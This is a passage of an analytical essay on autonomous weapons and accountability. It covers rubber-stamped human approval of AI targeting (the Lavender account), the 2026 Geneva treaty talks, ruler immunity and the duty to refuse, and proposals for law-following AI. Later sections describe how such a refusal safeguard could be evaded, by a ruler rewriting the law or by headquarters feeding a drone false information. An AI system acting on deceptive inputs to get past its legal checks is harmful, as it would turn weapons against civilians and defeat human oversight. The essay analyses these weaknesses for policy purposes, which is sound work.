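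These replies weaken Sparrow's argument for a complete ban, but they still leave families without compensation. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. This would give armies a financial reason to test the weapons carefully, although no court could make an unwilling state pay.

Political killings raise a different problem from accidents. A ruler who deliberately sends drones to kill protesters has committed a crime in the ordinary way, so Sparrow's responsibility gap doesn't apply. But he can claim that the drones malfunctioned. A prosecutor would need a reliable record of the orders to disprove this, and the ruler's own officials would probably be in charge of that record.

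### Approving targets at machine speed

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, doubt that requiring a person to approve each attack and answer for it would close the gap in responsibility in a fast war. They expect sensors and autonomous weapons to produce decisions faster than people can consider them. They think officers who can't slow the machines will approve many recommendations at once, accept them without checking, or change the system's settings so that fewer reach them. The software would then be making the decisions, even though the army would still claim to have a human in the loop.

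Their essay is an argument rather than an experiment. Its best evidence is what Israeli intelligence officers told journalists about Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as possible bombing targets. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another said 36,000 more were always waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 36,000 targets in 200 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, the same work would take about 18 years. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

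Experiments also suggest that people defer too easily. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers a rapid series of aerial pictures marked as friend or enemy, then showed one again unmarked and asked whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After each answer, a robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from roughly 70% to 50%. But the volunteers weren't soldiers, and they had seen each picture for less than a second, so they had good reason to doubt their memories.

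Knowing more about AI may help operators judge its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew most did so less. An army could teach its operators about AI, although this wouldn't give them more time to decide.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in the Lavender officer's position a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame for a system he barely controls, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A court could convict him for approving an illegal strike, so legally there is no responsibility gap. But he has no time to use his veto, so it would do little to restrain a ruler.

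### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International rules could bind a government that is willing to rewrite its own rules. The main talks on such rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

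Before the November 2026 review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

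The conference's members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument", which could be either a treaty or a set of recommendations, and to recommend which it should be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, A News reports. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

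Nakamitsu's optimism is defensible, since more than ten years of earlier talks had produced less than this. But the countries that blocked a treaty in 2026 include some of those most able to build the weapons, and they can block one again in 2028.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and write one with whoever will sign. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty outside the Geneva talks after those had failed to produce a ban. It led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they fear a Russian invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same difficulty, because countries that feel threatened are the least willing to give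 up a useful weapon.

Even a binding agreement in Geneva would do little against a ruler who attacked his own citizens. The convention covers armed conflict, including civil war, but expressly excludes riots and similar disturbances. If a president sent drones against a crowd, human rights law and his own country's law would apply instead. A treaty could still help indirectly. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and an army that obeyed such a ban would have none for a ruler to misuse.

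### When the ruler controls the prosecutors

All these rules need someone willing to enforce them. South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution for most crimes but not for insurrection, so prosecutors could legally indict Yoon while he was still formally president. In practice, they could do so because he had already lost, parliament had suspended his powers, and the police were prepared to arrest him.

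In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that a president who ordered Navy SEALs to assassinate a political rival would be immune. The majority accused the dissenters of fear-mongering but did not say that such a president could be prosecuted. A president can also pardon anyone who commits a federal offence on his orders.

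International courts depend on governments to make arrests. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023, but he still governs Russia. The Philippines handed over its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, but only after he had left office and his family had fallen out with his successor.

How much a ruler fears punishment therefore depends mainly on how likely he is to lose power. If he would get 30 years in prison after losing power and expects a 40% chance of losing it, his expected sentence is 12 years. If obedient machines cut that chance to 5%, his expected sentence falls to a year and a half without any change in the law.

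Liability can make a ruler more dangerous, because someone who expects prison has a strong reason to stay in power. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric (2018) found that leaders responsible for atrocities became less likely to go into exile after 1998, when prosecutions abroad became a serious threat. Fear of prosecution may also have stopped some leaders from committing atrocities, but that is much harder to measure.

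Subordinates usually have more to fear from the law than the ruler does, because an engineer or colonel has no immunity and may expect to outlast the government. If a ruler needs 5,000 people to run his drones, the prospect of a trial under the next government gives each of them a reason to refuse. Pardons weaken that reason, and so do machines that are better at keeping the ruler in power, because they make a change of government less likely.

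### The duty to refuse

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but following an order is no defence if it was manifestly unlawful, meaning that any reasonable person would have recognised it as criminal. An Israeli court gave one of the clearest statements of this duty in a case about killings at Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956 the army brought forward the curfew in several Arab villages, and a border police battalion commander told his officers to shoot anyone found outside after five o'clock. Many villagers were still at work and couldn't have known. One platoon killed about 50 people as they came home to Kafr Qasim. Other platoon commanders received the same instructions but held their fire, and almost nobody died in their villages.

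The court convicted eight of the men involved. The judge wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying above it. The punishments were light, and all eight were free within a few years. Still, under the judgment, a soldier may have to disobey such an order, and the other platoon commanders had done so before any court required it.

Drones could enforce that curfew without any platoon commanders. The order would become a program setting that makes the drones attack anyone moving outdoors in a certain area after a certain hour. Nobody would look at a farmer on a bicycle and decide whether to shoot him. The Pentagon's law of war manual treats the rules on attacks as obligations for people, not weapons, so the soldier's duty to refuse doesn't pass to the drone that replaces him.

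The duty still applies to the officer who gives the instruction and to the technician who enters it. But far fewer people can refuse, and they decide in an office, ahead of time. Suppose eight platoon commanders were each ordered to attack a different village, and each independently had an even chance of refusing. On average four villages would be spared, and the chance that all eight were attacked would be one in 256. With a single technician, that chance would be one in two, and his commander could look for another if he refused.

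Technicians may also fail to recognise the order as criminal. The same code for shooting at anything that moves might be used lawfully in an empty minefield or to commit murder in a village. In Seoul, soldiers who could see the crowd and the parliament building had a much better idea of what they were being asked to do. An army could reduce this danger by requiring commanders to tell the technicians where and why they will use each setting.

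### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), lawyers Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users but will commit crimes for them. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and governments would have to be especially careful to use only agents that obey the law. Forethought's proposal that military AI should refuse to take part in a coup applies the same idea to a single crime.

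Drones that refused to attack unarmed civilians would restore part of the protection lost when machines replace soldiers who can refuse orders. At Kafr Qasim, such drones would have protected all the villagers, including those who faced a platoon commander who obeyed the order to shoot. Threats of a court martial or offers of promotion would also have no effect on them.

Lawyers often disagree about what the law allows. American law generally forbids soldiers to act as police, but the Insurrection Act lets the president use them against a rebellion, and courts usually give him wide freedom to decide when one exists. A drone that checked whether its deployment was legal might find a signed proclamation and proceed. Yoon's decree banned parliament's activities, so a machine that treated the latest decree as the law might have helped him. To avoid this, it would have needed to recognise that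 the constitution overrode the decree, and there was no court ruling that night to rely on.

A ruler can also change the law. The German parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws by decree in March 1933, after his government had kept Communist deputies from voting. A machine that obeyed whatever law was in force would have carried out his decrees more reliably than people did. O'Keefe and colleagues mainly have in mind countries with working courts and legislatures, where their proposal makes much more sense.

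False information may be an easier way around the refusal. A commander could tell a drone that the people in a building are armed attackers who have killed the hostages. Soldiers at the door might notice that the people are clerks with fire extinguishers, but a drone that gets its information from headquarters might not. If the drone rejected all information from headquarters, an enemy could exploit that in wartime.

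These problems are a good reason to begin with a short list of clear prohibitions, such as firing on unarmed people or entering parliament by force. The standard of manifest illegality is similar, since nobody expects a private to settle a constitutional dispute before he obeys. A short list would miss many crimes, but it would cover several of the acts a coup is most likely to need.

The Pentagon would also have to want such a machine. Trump's memorandum calls for AI that operates under law and policy, which fits the proposal. It also requires contracts to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system. An ability to refuse that the Pentagon ordered and tested would probably meet both requirements, but one that a supplier insisted on could lead to a dispute like Anthropic's.

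Small attack drones can't carry software that can assess whether an attack is lawful, since their computers can do little more than recognise a vehicle. An army would have to put the legal check in a larger system that approves each mission before the drones take off. The people who run that system could then stop an unlawful attack, but if a ruler replaced them or launched the drones without the system, nothing in the drones would prevent the attack.
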